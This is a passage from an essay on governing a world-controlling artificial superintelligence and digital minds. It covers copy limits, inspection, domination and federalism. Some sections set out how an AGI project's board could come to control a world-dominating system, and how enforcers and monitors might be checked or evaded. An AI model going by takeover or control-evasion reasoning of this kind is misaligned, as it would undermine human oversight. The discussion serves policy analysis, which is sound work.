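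No single country could keep wages high by limiting copies of digital minds, because a company could rent digital workers abroad and receive their work online. A worldwide limit might succeed, but Hanson warns that it would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. National governments could instead tax digital industry and pay their citizens an income. A country with no data centres would have little to tax, so its people might need help from abroad. That is a good reason for an international agreement, but a singleton could survive without the agreement.

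### What each rule would do

| Rule | Loyal armies | Votes and welfare | Low wages | What inspectors must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on copies | Helps if it counts speed as well as numbers | Limits both | Helps if worldwide | Every running mind |
| Endowment for each copy | Does little, since a rich power can pay | Limits welfare claims but not votes | Gives each mind some income besides wages | Each new copy and its savings |
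| Limit on hardware alone | Limits total numbers but not whose copies fill them | Slows growth | Slows the fall | Where large computers are |
| Ban on certain kinds of mind | Helps if inspectors can detect the banned motives | Does little | Does little | What each mind wants |
| Fixed voting weights | Does nothing | Protects votes in a world body | Does nothing | Nothing about individual minds |

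A quota that limited only the number of minds would be easy to evade, because one mind running at a thousand times human speed can do roughly as much work as a thousand ordinary ones. The quota would also have to define what counts as a copy. In the economy Hanson describes, most ems (brain emulations) exist for a single short task, so a country might create and delete billions in a day.

Requiring an endowment for each new digital mind works best as a safeguard against poverty. Shulman and Bostrom mention that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating it. If a mind cost $100 a year to run and savings earned 2% above inflation, $5,000 would support it indefinitely. A billion minds would need $5 trillion, which would deter a prankster but perhaps not a superpower. The deterrent would also weaken as minds became cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that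 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of running a mind fell as fast, the endowment for each mind would be about $385 after one year and $30 after two.

With a limit on hardware alone, inspectors would not have to decide who is conscious or which minds are copies of others. But the limit would weaken as software improved, as would the compute caps in the MIRI draft treaty, because better software could run more minds on the same chips. It would also let a dictator use every permitted chip to run copies of one loyal guard.

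Banning the loyal guard directly would mean policing beliefs. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. An em with a similar view might sincerely believe that deletion is no worse than forgetting an evening. A ban on minds willing to be deleted would outlaw that belief, and a ban on minds willing to die for a cause would exclude many human soldiers. Regulating armies seems better than regulating the minds in them. Bostrom and Shulman propose that countries build autonomous AI forces only under the joint control of several groups in society, so that nobody can use them for a coup.

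### Limiting the reproduction of others

If digital minds have moral status, limiting their copying means limiting somebody's reproduction. Governments have an ugly record of restricting reproduction. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced many women to have abortions or sterilizations. A rule that applied only to digital minds would also resemble the laws that once restricted marriage and childbearing by race.

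Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They think that if anyone could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict how fast people could do it, since a few irresponsible parents could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. The argument for limiting very rapid reproduction is persuasive, but it does not justify forbidding a digital mind to have any descendants, just as the machine would not justify forbidding ordinary pregnancy.

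Enforcing a limit on copying could be worse than the limit itself, because inspectors who searched a digital mind's computer might be able to read its thoughts. Yet without inspection, an owner could secretly imprison or torture a mind, or make thousands of copies of it against its will. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want society to be able to govern all hardware that can run minds, including private computers, and compare this to the services that protect children from abuse. Digital minds might want such protection, but they would have reason to fear it if only humans appointed the inspectors.

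An authority that found a million illegal copies could not simply delete them, since that might be mass killing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them. The authority could also disarm the copies and punish whoever made them. If running them at full speed were unaffordable, it could run them at a thousandth of the speed for about a thousandth of the cost. They would remain alive, but nearly three years would pass outside during each of their days.

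Consent does not remove the objection either. Hanson suggests that copies could agree before their creation to a life that ends when they can no longer pay for it. But the original mind makes that decision while it is comfortable, and Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass.

### The smallest rule that protects a singleton

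To protect itself, a singleton needs to limit how much computing power any one group commands, but not how many copies of a digital mind anyone makes. If the singleton must be three times as strong as any challenger, each group has to stay below a third of its strength. The limit must be lower if a group can grow before anyone stops it. If a group could double its strength every month and inspectors needed two months to find and stop it, the limit would be a twelfth of the singleton's strength. If they needed six months, it would be about half a percent.

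Idle computers would have to count toward the limit, because a group could fill them with digital soldiers within hours. Copies of the same mind would also have to count as one group, even if they had different employers, since they might act together without planning to. Inspectors would therefore need to know which minds in large data centres were copies of each other, but not what those minds thought or wanted. A family of digital minds on a few computers would be far below the limit and could have as many descendants as its hardware could hold.

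Governments might be more willing to admit inspectors if they helped supply them. Shulman describes joint monitoring teams made of copies from each side, in which every member can alert the outside world to a violation. The operators would regularly reset the teams to a saved state so that the members could not pass on military secrets.

This rule would not prevent several groups from secretly forming an alliance, so the singleton would need an extra margin, as it would against alliances of states. It also would not stop selection from gradually replacing minds that enjoy their lives with minds that only work. Countries could let wages fall to the cost of electricity or allow a party to create its own voters. A company could run a million miserable copies of one obedient clerk, and only the local government could stop it as long as the copies threatened nobody.

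## Overwhelming power with a narrow mandate

A singleton that let a company run a million miserable copies of one clerk could still free them at any time. Such a singleton is called minimal because it does little, but it would have more power than any government in history. Which description matters more depends largely on whether unused power still affects the people living under it.

### Why a small task needs so much power

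In April 1993 the UN Security Council declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army took the town from about 400 lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers and murdered some 8,000 men and boys. The peacekeepers had only one small area to protect, but they still needed to be stronger than the army that attacked it.

The strength an enforcer needs depends on its strongest opponent and hardly at all on how many tasks it has. Suppose a singleton enforces ten rules, a great power might resist any of them, and the singleton must be three times as strong as that power to be sure of winning. If its founders cut nine of the rules, the singleton will need fewer inspectors, but it must still be three times as strong as the great power. A weaker enforcer would be enough only if the founders cut every rule that a great power might want to break, and those are mostly the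 rules that people want a singleton for.

The necessary abilities also have many other uses. To disarm Russia without bloodshed, an ASI would have to find hidden weapons, break into the computers that control them, and perhaps persuade some commanders to stand down. It could use the same abilities to rig a mayoral election in Lyon. A battery of anti-missile guns couldn't be used that way, but a challenger who knew the enforcer had only these guns would attack with something other than missiles.

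### How an AI project could end up governing the world

An organization might acquire this much power without anyone giving it a mandate. Forethought describes how this could happen to the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The project has to decide what its AI should obey. It may write the AI a constitution, but somebody must settle unclear cases and approve amendments, and the obvious candidate is the project's own governing board. If the AI then quickly improves itself into an ASI and nobody intervenes in time, the board will control a machine that could dominate the world and will decide whether to keep that power.

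The likelihood of this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts, how far the project can get without outside suppliers, and who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up governing, because its government has far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. Foreign countries might still restrain a single government's project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until the government shared its model. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, since it would have more force and might include the whole chip supply chain.

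Forethought still prefers a consortium of democracies, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join such a project, only 31% approved.

A consortium seems safer for its members than a project run by one government, but it could be more dangerous for everyone else, because the countries that might have restrained the project would now belong to it. Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, partly so that they do not steal the model or attack. But countries usually believe a promise because they can punish whoever breaks it, and an outsider such as Brazil could not punish the owners of an ASI. To trust the promise, Brazil would have to inspect the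 system's design before the system became too powerful to change.

A board that wanted only to keep the peace would still govern in one respect. If it could easily stop any famine or coup, it would be permitting every one that occurred. Victims would ask it for help, and it would have to answer them, even if it always said that their problem lay outside its mandate.

### Freedom under a power that does nothing

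According to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. He compared a person's options to doors and held that all should be open, even those the person does not want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. By this standard, which philosophers call *non-interference*, a night watchman would take away little freedom and might add a great deal by preventing invasions.

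In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that open doors are not enough for freedom. Suppose a doorkeeper stands beside them and can shut any door he likes. Even if he never shuts one, people get through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and defines freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has such control over a person's choices. The idea goes back to republican writers in ancient Rome, who regarded a slave with a kind master as still a slave. Pettit finds a modern parallel in workers whose employer can fire them at will.

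The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* applies the idea to countries, using the example of an empire that leaves one of its colonies almost entirely alone. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made the colonists less free, which many people find hard to accept. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that England's power to make the American colonists pay one penny was also a power to make them pay their last. A minimal singleton would resemble the empire in the example, since it would rarely demand anything of people but could always take everything they had.

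Some philosophers reply that non-domination just means security against interference. On their view, the power to interfere matters only because it might be used. Suppose Estonia faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of invasion each year, and a night watchman would replace this with a one-in-a-million chance that the watchman itself turned on Estonia. Estonians would then be a thousand times more secure. Republican theorists answer that slaves with an exceptionally kind master are also fairly secure, but still need him to have less power over them.

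The republicans seem right that the slaves still lack something. But states already dominate one another, and small countries have long planned around what a powerful neighbour might do. A night watchman might replace Estonia's dangerous neighbour with a more distant and predictable master, while the United States would have a master for the first time. Since domination comes in degrees, Estonians could consistently want the watchman while believing that it would dominate them.

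The probabilities are also guesses. Nobody has observed an ASI in sole charge of the world, so nobody could confidently put the chance of abuse at one in a million. People who care only about interference therefore have their own reason to want checks on the watchman.

### Rules for an enforcer that nobody can overrule

Pettit accepts that a state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them, but he does not think every powerful authority dominates people. He asks who controls how the authority uses its power. Republicans object only to arbitrary power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what makes power arbitrary.

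On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably control it, even when circumstances change. A night-watchman AI might meet this standard better than any human government, because a police officer who obeys the law could still break it, while an AI whose designers had fully succeeded would have no inclination to break its rules in any situation. People would then have little reason to resent its power over them.

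It would be hard to know whether a night watchman would follow its rules reliably. Citizens of an ordinary state learn how well its rules hold by watching officials test them and courts push back. People could not safely learn this about a night watchman, because by the time it broke an important rule nobody could correct it. Whoever interpreted the rules in unclear cases would also have a doorkeeper's power, even if the machine itself had none.

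On the democratic account, the people affected must control the power themselves. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If the great powers designed a night watchman together, they might be in Andrea's position, but a farmer in Peru would not be, because nobody would have asked the farmer for instructions.

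Pettit wants people to control their government by electing its main officials and challenging its decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Officials would also have to respect entrenched rights and justify their decisions by considerations that all sides recognize as relevant. A system passes his "tough-luck test" if people who lose from a decision have reason to think they were just unlucky, and not that somebody hostile or indifferent to them had rigged it. Under the amendment rule in the night-watchman proposal, China could block the repeal of a rule but Peru could not. Peruvians would therefore have good reason to suspect more than bad luck if a rule that hurt them stayed or one that helped them was repealed.

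Pettit also thinks citizens with general support should be able to overthrow a corrupted constitution by extraordinary and ideally peaceful means. Ordinary governments can be overthrown this way because they need people to run the trains and staff the barracks. A night watchman would not need anyone's labour, and its duty to preserve itself would require it to resist.

A democratic world republic might do better, because its citizens would be part of the singleton and could control it from within. But they could also vote to widen its mandate, so nobody could promise that it would stay narrow. Denying them that vote would put an important part of the system outside their control. Constitutions usually compromise by making amendments difficult, and a world republic could do the same, though its voters could not learn from other countries when a rule had become foolish.

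A singleton would also face the charge that it dominates people because they cannot escape it. Pettit argues that having to live under some state does not by itself mean that anyone dominates people, because no agent created or maintains the worldwide system of states. That defense would not cover the night watchman, since someone would have deliberately built it and made it inescapable.

### The shadow of hierarchy

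Unused power also changes how people behave. People bargain differently when a higher authority could step in, an effect political scientists call the *shadow of hierarchy*. Kazama, a Japanese scholar of public policy, traces the phrase to Fritz Scharpf, who presented it in the 1990s as a condition for successful negotiations among self-governing parties. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, explain that the authority can use threats or inducements. For example, legislators may threaten an industry with an unwelcome law unless it changes its practices. How companies respond depends on how likely they think the law is and what they expect it to contain.

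*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, by Héritier and Sandra Eckert, examines how this worked in two European industries that agreed to regulate their own environmental impact. Plastics companies agreed because they feared legislation, and paper companies because they feared stricter legislation. Once the companies had averted it, officials put little pressure on them to keep their promises. Self-regulation was ineffective in plastics but worked better in paper, where companies had strong market incentives to follow through.

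The threat in the plastics case was weaker than it might have been, because the European Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred voluntary agreements. A unified singleton would have no such disagreement and could keep watching after the bargain was made, so its threat would probably have a much stronger effect than the Commission's.

A threat with a stronger effect may not lead to a better outcome. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a negotiation that a credible threat seems to have ruined. Companies that combined rail and road transport were designing a common European shipping container. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on a model that could hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25. In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by hinting that it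 would legislate if the industry did not adopt a single standard. The companies believed the threat, and the negotiation began to fail almost at once.

Meyer argues that the threat exposed a technical process to political conflict. The Commission never specified what it would do, and rumours spread about tax incentives, conditions on subsidies and a phase-out of all other containers. Shipping companies that could have ignored a voluntary standard presumably now had a reason to fight over it. Similarly, countries negotiating a fishing treaty under a singleton might lobby its interpreters instead of talking to each other.

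Börzel and Risse (2009), in *Governance Without Government*, argue that where states are too weak to enforce rules, other pressures can serve the same purpose, including what they call the shadows of anarchy, the market and community. Rival countries now bargain partly in the shadow of anarchy, because each knows what the other could do to it if talks failed. A singleton that banned war would change what they expected to happen in that case.

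### A land dispute that the enforcer never touches

Suppose states A and B both want a piece of land worth 100, which B holds. A would win a war with a probability of 0.7, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting itself. A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Their combined total would be 60 after a war but is 100 in peace, so peace saves them 40. If they split that saving equally, A gets 50 + 20 = 70 and B gets 10 + 20 = 30. B might give A seven-tenths of the land, or keep all of it and pay A 70.

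Now suppose an enforcer forbids war and protects whoever is in possession. A gets nothing if the talks fail, so B has no reason to offer A anything and keeps all 100. The enforcer has shifted 70 from A to B without issuing an order. If A and B would have settled peacefully anyway, it has not prevented any fighting.

The enforcer is more useful if talks sometimes fail. With a 10% chance of war, A could expect 68 without the enforcer and B could expect 28, for a total of 96. Banning war would save the missing 4, but A would lose its 68 and would surely refuse to sign. B could pay A between 68 and 72 to agree, which would leave neither worse off. B would have to pay before the enforcer started work, because afterwards it would have no reason to pay unless the enforcer had the additional function of making countries keep their agreements.

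A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a similar point about the whole plan. War is now the last resort in international bargaining, so if the watchman bans it, much depends on what replaces it. Major powers might object to any version of the plan that left them worse off than they expected to be without a watchman.

Other rules would produce other bargains, as long as the two states still split any savings equally.

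| What both states expect of the enforcer | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| There is no enforcer, or it makes an exception for this dispute | 70 | 30 |
| It has an even chance of stopping an attack before any fighting | 35 | 65 |
| It bans war and sends the dispute to a court, where A has a 40% chance of winning and each side pays costs of 5 | 40 | 60 |
| It bans war and protects possession | 0 | 100 |

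None of these rules is neutral, even if the enforcer never has to act under any of them. If its response is uncertain, B gains 0.7 for each percentage point added to the chance that the enforcer will stop an attack. Suppose an official remarked informally that the chance was 60% rather than 50%, and both states believed it. A's share would fall from 35 to 28. Governments would pay close attention to such an official and might offer favours.

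Whether B deserves the gain depends on how it came to hold the land. If A is a bully with a bad claim, the ban on war means that B no longer suffers for being weak, but if B stole the land last year, the enforcer helps it keep what it stole. A ban announced in advance would also encourage countries to seize what they could before it took effect.

African governments faced this problem when they became independent. In 1964 their leaders resolved to respect the colonial borders, however badly Europeans had drawn them. Somalia, which claimed Somali-inhabited land in Ethiopia and Kenya, refused to accept this, and in 1977 it invaded Ethiopia and lost. Wars between African states over borders have been fairly rare, probably in part because of this rule. But much of the harm from keeping the old borders has fallen on the peoples they divided.

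### Reducing the influence

A singleton that rarely acted would be minimal in scope, but it could still influence almost every important bargain in the world. Its designers could reduce some of that influence.

The enforcer's designers could publish precise rules. If both states in the land dispute knew exactly when the enforcer would intervene, officials could not shift the outcome with hints, and nobody would gain by flattering them. The container companies might also have fared better if the Commission had told them what law to expect. But a government that knows exactly what triggers intervention can do anything just short of it. In 2014 Russia used soldiers without insignia to take Crimea and at first denied that they were Russian. An enforcer that had promised to stop only declared invasions would have had to allow this. Its designers would want some vagueness to deter such tricks,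 but they would then have to accept that it gives officials some influence.

They could also separate the system that judges from the one that acts. If the judge wrongly approved 1% of improper actions, and a second system independently missed 1% of those errors, one improper action in 10,000 would get through. If the two systems came from the same laboratory and shared half of their mistakes, about one in 200 would. Separation would also fail if the system that held the weapons could ignore the others, so it should be unable to use force without their approval. The judge could also, like a court, rule only on complaints that governments brought to it. That would give it fewer chances to steer world politics, though it might have to make an exception for secret weapons, since governments could not complain about weapons they did not know existed.

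A third reform would deny the enforcer any power to reward. Pettit holds that an offer people can refuse only adds to their options, but he also warns that people in urgent need may come to depend on someone else's offers. Poor countries can be in that position. In November 1990 Yemen voted against the Security Council resolution authorizing force against Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States soon cut its aid to Yemen. An enforcer that could not trade, lend or give aid would have no such favours to withdraw. The night-watchman proposal would let the enforcer take part in the world economy, so under this reform it would need another source of income. Governments could pay it a contribution that neither they nor the enforcer could change.

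Protection is also a kind of reward. If two countries needed help at once, an enforcer that could choose between them might favour the more obedient one. Its rules would therefore have to determine which country it helps first, for example the one where the most lives are in danger.

These reforms would reduce what the enforcer and its officials could gain by using their discretion. They would not change the outcome of the land dispute, because even a perfectly clear and impartial ban on war would let B keep everything. Only the founders could change that, by settling who owned what before the ban began or by giving a court the power to move borders afterwards.

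Some fear would also remain. During the Cold War, Finland kept its elections, markets and independence, but its politicians and editors took care not to offend the Soviet Union. In 1974 a Finnish publisher abandoned plans to publish *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet prison camps, and a publisher in Sweden printed the first volume in Finnish. Soviet limits were largely unwritten, so cautious Finns had to guess where they were. People under a night watchman with published rules would have to guess less. But they would still know that nobody could help them if it stopped following those rules, so some would probably avoid anything it might later forbid.

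## Governments and markets beneath a singleton

People would have less to fear from a night watchman if its rules reliably kept it out of their schools, taxes and markets. Lawmakers have been writing rules of this kind for more than two centuries. Some have worked and many have failed, but none was written to limit a singleton.

### How to reserve matters for lower governments

One method is to list what the higher authority may do and leave everything else to the governments below it. James Madison defended the proposed American Constitution this way in *Federalist, no. 45*, in January 1788. He wrote that the federal government's powers would be "few and defined" and mostly concern war, peace, negotiation and foreign commerce, while the states' powers would be "numerous and indefinite" and cover whatever ordinarily affects people's lives, liberties and property.

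Besides relying on the list, Madison expected the states to win most contests with the federal government, because state legislatures would elect the senators, the states would employ far more officials, and people would probably side with the states.

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (European Union 2020, consolidated text) allows the Union to act only within the powers its members have given it. In most fields, it must also respect *subsidiarity*, which means acting only where lower authorities cannot achieve the aim adequately. When it does act, it may do no more than the aim requires. A singleton that followed Article 5 might have the power to inspect laboratories everywhere, but it would have to leave Brazil's to Brazilian inspectors as long as they did the job adequately.

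Subsidiarity would restrain a singleton least in the fields where the singleton was most likely to act. For example, national governments could not adequately protect against a weakest-link danger such as an engineered pathogen on their own, so subsidiarity would allow the singleton to step in.

The United Nations Charter divides authority by subject. The Security Council is responsible for international peace, and Article 2(7) bars the organization from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". But this protection does not apply to enforcement measures, and the Council itself decides what threatens the peace, so the exception can be very wide. South Africa insisted that apartheid was its own affair, but in 1977 the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on it. In 1994 the Council authorized force to restore Haiti's elected president, whom soldiers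 had overthrown.

### A farmer's wheat

The best-known case of a list of powers failing to limit a government concerns Roscoe Filburn's wheat. Under a law meant to raise wheat prices, the American government allotted Filburn 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop. He sowed 23, harvested 239 bushels from the extra land and owed a penalty of $117.11. He usually sold some of his wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for his household and kept the rest for seed. Filburn argued that growing wheat and using it on the same farm was a local matter, outside Congress's power over commerce among the states.

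In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could regulate wheat that farmers grew for their own use. Congress had power over the interstate wheat trade, including its prices, and home-grown wheat affects the price because farmers who grow it do not have to buy any. Filburn's 239 bushels were only about a four-millionth of that year's American crop, but the amount that all farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average production. Congress could therefore regulate each farmer because their combined effect was substantial.

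The justices refused to decide the case on labels like "production" and "indirect". But a list of powers excludes very little if a power covers everything that affects its subject and officials may add up the effects of everyone who does the same thing. A power over the price of wheat would then cover what people eat for breakfast, because that affects the price too.

This reasoning is hard to resist because its factual claims are often true. Suppose a singleton may prevent forbidden AI training. Ten million home computers linked together might be able to train a dangerous model, even though one makes no difference, so exempting them could defeat the mandate. The singleton could then use the same argument to regulate schools, since they produce programmers. To prevent this, its founders would have to specify how directly something must affect the forbidden activity before the singleton may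 regulate it. They might limit its power to equipment and materials that people could use in that activity, and exclude whatever merely gives people the skill or desire for it.

American judges eventually set a limit. According to Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Supreme Court did not strike down another major federal law on commerce grounds until *US v. Lopez* in 1995. The law in that case banned guns near schools, and the government had argued that guns harm education and therefore the economy. Congress passed the ban again the next year but limited it to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, a condition that nearly all guns meet.

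### Where limits have held

American federalism is not unusual in this respect. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) scored who controlled 22 policy fields in six federations, at ten-year intervals since each was founded. Scores run from 1 (exclusive central control) to 7 (exclusive state or provincial control). Australia, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States all became more centralized, while Canada became slightly less so. In Australia and Switzerland, every recorded shift in lawmaking power gave the central government more control. Across the six countries, more than three-quarters of the shifts in lawmaking power moved a field by only one point, so there was seldom an obvious moment to resist.

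The way a constitution divides powers seems to have had little effect on how much authority regional governments kept. The American, Australian and Swiss constitutions reserve unlisted powers to the states or cantons, which still lost a great deal of authority. Canada's provinces have no such protection, yet they kept more. Dardanelli and colleagues put more weight on how closely the economy is integrated, how strongly people identify with the whole country, and how judges see the balance between central and regional power.

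Judges were especially important in Canada. Its constitution of 1867 gave the central government power over "trade and commerce", without the American restriction to trade among the states. But the highest court of appeal was a committee of judges in London, who read the phrase narrowly and in 1925 struck down a federal law on labour disputes. These judges belonged to neither the Canadian government nor the provinces, whereas a singleton's subjects would have nobody outside it to appeal to.

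People also wanted some of the centralization. In Switzerland, it came mainly through constitutional amendments, which voters had to approve. But policing and schools are still among the least centralized fields in all six countries.

Powers can also return to lower levels of government. In 1919 Americans amended their Constitution to ban alcohol nationwide, and in 1933, after the ban failed, they amended it again to return control of alcohol to the states. In Europe, national parliaments can object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, enough parliaments have objected to force a review three times. The European Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to strike, and kept the other two. The EU's court has never struck down a law for breaching the principle, so to the extent that subsidiarity has worked, it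 has worked through political pressure.

### Following the money

Central funding can undo a division of powers even when the law leaves it in place. Wallis and Oates (1998) report in *The Impact of the New Deal on American Federalism* that the federal share of American public spending rose from 34% in 1902 to 58% in 1992. State and local spending still grew from about 5% of national output to 16%, because government as a whole grew so much. But state and local governments came to depend on federal grants, which supplied less than 1% of their revenue in 1902 and 21% in 1992.

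In 1984 Congress used highway grants to regain some control over alcohol. It threatened to withhold money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. A singleton that collected taxes and gave grants could influence schools and hospitals the same way, without any formal power over them.

The figures below are for 2023. Those for the United Kingdom and New Zealand come from the OECD, and the others come from a Cato Institute chart.

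| Country | Central government's share of public spending |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | 88% |
| United Kingdom | 80% |
| United States | 54% |
| OECD average | 44% |
| Canada | 27% |
| Switzerland | 16% |

Spending is only a rough guide to control. The OECD counts social security funds separately, which makes some central governments look smaller than they are. Swiss cantons also carry out many federal laws, and Dardanelli and colleagues found law-making about as centralized in Switzerland as in the United States.

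Denmark is more encouraging for minimalists because it shows that an authority can leave a great deal to others without being forced to. It is not a federation, and its parliament could take over local services by passing a law, yet local governments do 64% of public spending. However, Danish voters can punish a parliament that reverses this arrangement, a check that people under a night watchman would lack.

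### A narrow mandate that its members weakened

The United Nations, by contrast, was too weak to keep the peace against a great power. Under the Charter, it depends on its members for money and for troops, which they were supposed to make available on request. In their preliminary study *Research note on the UN Charter* (Forethought, 2026), van der Merwe and Hadshar report that the committee meant to organize a serious UN force was effectively defunct by 1948 because of the Cold War. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union also began using their vetoes on matters other than war and peace, and each could obstruct whatever it disliked.

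According to the Global Governance Forum's *A Brief History of Global Governance*, the Soviet Union would join only a "defanged, minimalist" UN. Yet its scope kept growing. Campaigners at the founding conference had no success on security or the veto, but they got education and human rights into the Charter. Agencies for children, refugees and the environment followed. Governments tolerated these additions partly because they could usually ignore them.

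The mandate changed even though the text of the Charter hardly did. Members have amended the Charter only five times, each time to make room for a larger membership.

### Members that cannot leave or resist

The UN's members could weaken it because it needed them. Limits on other higher authorities have also depended on the power of the governments below them. Britain left the European Union in 2020. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, which gave Canadian politicians a strong reason to respect the provinces. In *Federalist* no. 46, Madison calculated that the federal government could maintain an army of at most 30,000 men, while the state militias would have nearly half a million. A singleton needs to be stronger than everyone beneath it, so the balance of force would favor the singleton instead.

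Rulers have also accepted limits to raise money. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. An enforcer with its own machines and income would not need to accept limits for this reason.

However, a singleton might lack some of the reasons federations have had for centralizing. Citizens asked their central governments for pensions, health care and uniform rules, and politicians who wanted their votes provided them. A night watchman with a fixed mandate would not seek votes, though the politicians of a world republic would. War also encourages centralization. The federal share of American government spending rose from 45% in 1940 to 82% in 1946, and in Wallis and Oates's figures it has never returned to its prewar level. A singleton would have no foreign wars to fight, but treating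 existential threats as a permanent emergency could also encourage it to centralize.

The Åland Islands show that a powerful authority can respect the autonomy of people who can neither leave nor resist. The islands have about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. In 1921 the League of Nations decided that they should belong to Finland but keep their language and self-government. Finland could easily have overpowered them, yet it has kept to the arrangement for a century.

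China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for fifty years from 1997 and kept responsibility for defence and foreign affairs. In 2020, after large protests, Beijing imposed a national security law that extended its mandate for security to politics. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs and commercial courts, but the authorities have jailed many opposition politicians and the main opposition newspaper has closed.

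Finland had reasons for restraint that a singleton would not have, including its reputation and the interest of neighbouring Sweden. But its laws and habits probably mattered too, and a singleton's designers would have to reproduce those.

### Minimum rights

A singleton that leaves governments alone can leave them free to oppress people. For decades, limits on federal power protected slavery in the American South, and later segregation. A singleton could survive and prevent extinction without guaranteeing anyone's rights, so on that view guaranteeing rights is a separate aim rather than a core function.

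The best argument for including some of them is that a ban on war removes a protection people now have. A singleton that only stopped invasions would have shielded the Khmer Rouge from the Vietnamese invasion that ended its mass killings. But the singleton need not stop such killings itself. It could, for example, permit a coalition to intervene after an independent court had confirmed them. This would require a rule and a court, but no police force inside each country.

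Enforcing other rights would require much more intrusion. Mass killing is hard to hide because satellites can detect it and refugees can report it, but torture in a police station can stay hidden unless somebody inspects the station. To enforce a ban on slavery against the company with a million miserable copies of one clerk, the singleton would also have to decide whether those copies were persons.

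A short guarantee can grow in scope, just as a list of powers can. Since 1868 the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Federal judges have relied on those words in striking down school segregation, unequal voting districts, and bans on interracial and same-sex marriage. Many people rightly welcome those decisions, but marriage is one of the matters a minimal singleton would supposedly leave to others.

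A guarantee can be weak when members control its enforcement, as in the European Union. The EU's treaty commits members to democracy and the rule of law. It lets them suspend the votes of a government that seriously and persistently breaches these values, but only if all the other governments agree that a breach exists. For years, Poland and Hungary each had an ally in the other that could block this agreement, and neither lost its vote. The EU had more effect when it withheld money.

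A singleton could enforce rights much more reliably, which makes the choice of rights more important. A few prohibitions, such as those on mass killing and slavery, would leave most ways of life alone, but a guarantee of equal treatment would forbid many religious and traditional ones. People may have good moral reasons for wanting that guarantee, but a singleton that enforced it would no longer be minimal.

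### How many people should hold power

Some people want diversity beneath a singleton for its own sake, and others want it because it may lead to a better future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many *powerholders*, the people who collectively shape the future, would give the best chance of a nearly ideal outcome. From this narrow perspective, the best number is about 10^4 to 10^6.

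One model divides powerholders into three groups. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values across the universe, "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" care little about distant galaxies. After an auction of space, bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant resources, and the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share. A small group of powerholders may include no bodhisattvas, so adding people makes it more likely that there is at least one. Once there are many bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people in the same proportions does not change the expected share.

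A fourth group, "destroyers", would reduce the value to zero if even one of them held power. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and, in the last column, one in a million is a destroyer.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
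| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0% |

Another model concerns *moral public goods*, which everybody values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on the shared good a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own favourite project. If 1,000 people each contribute one unit, each person's gain equals their contribution. With more than 1,000 people, everyone gains overall. Forethought considers valuations down to a millionth plausible, so including up to a million people might be useful. Diversity could also improve people's thinking about values. A lone dictator may hear only flattery, and most of the gain from having equals who disagree comes with the first 10 to 100 powerholders. A group much smaller than 10,000 might not include any supporters of a rare but important moral insight.

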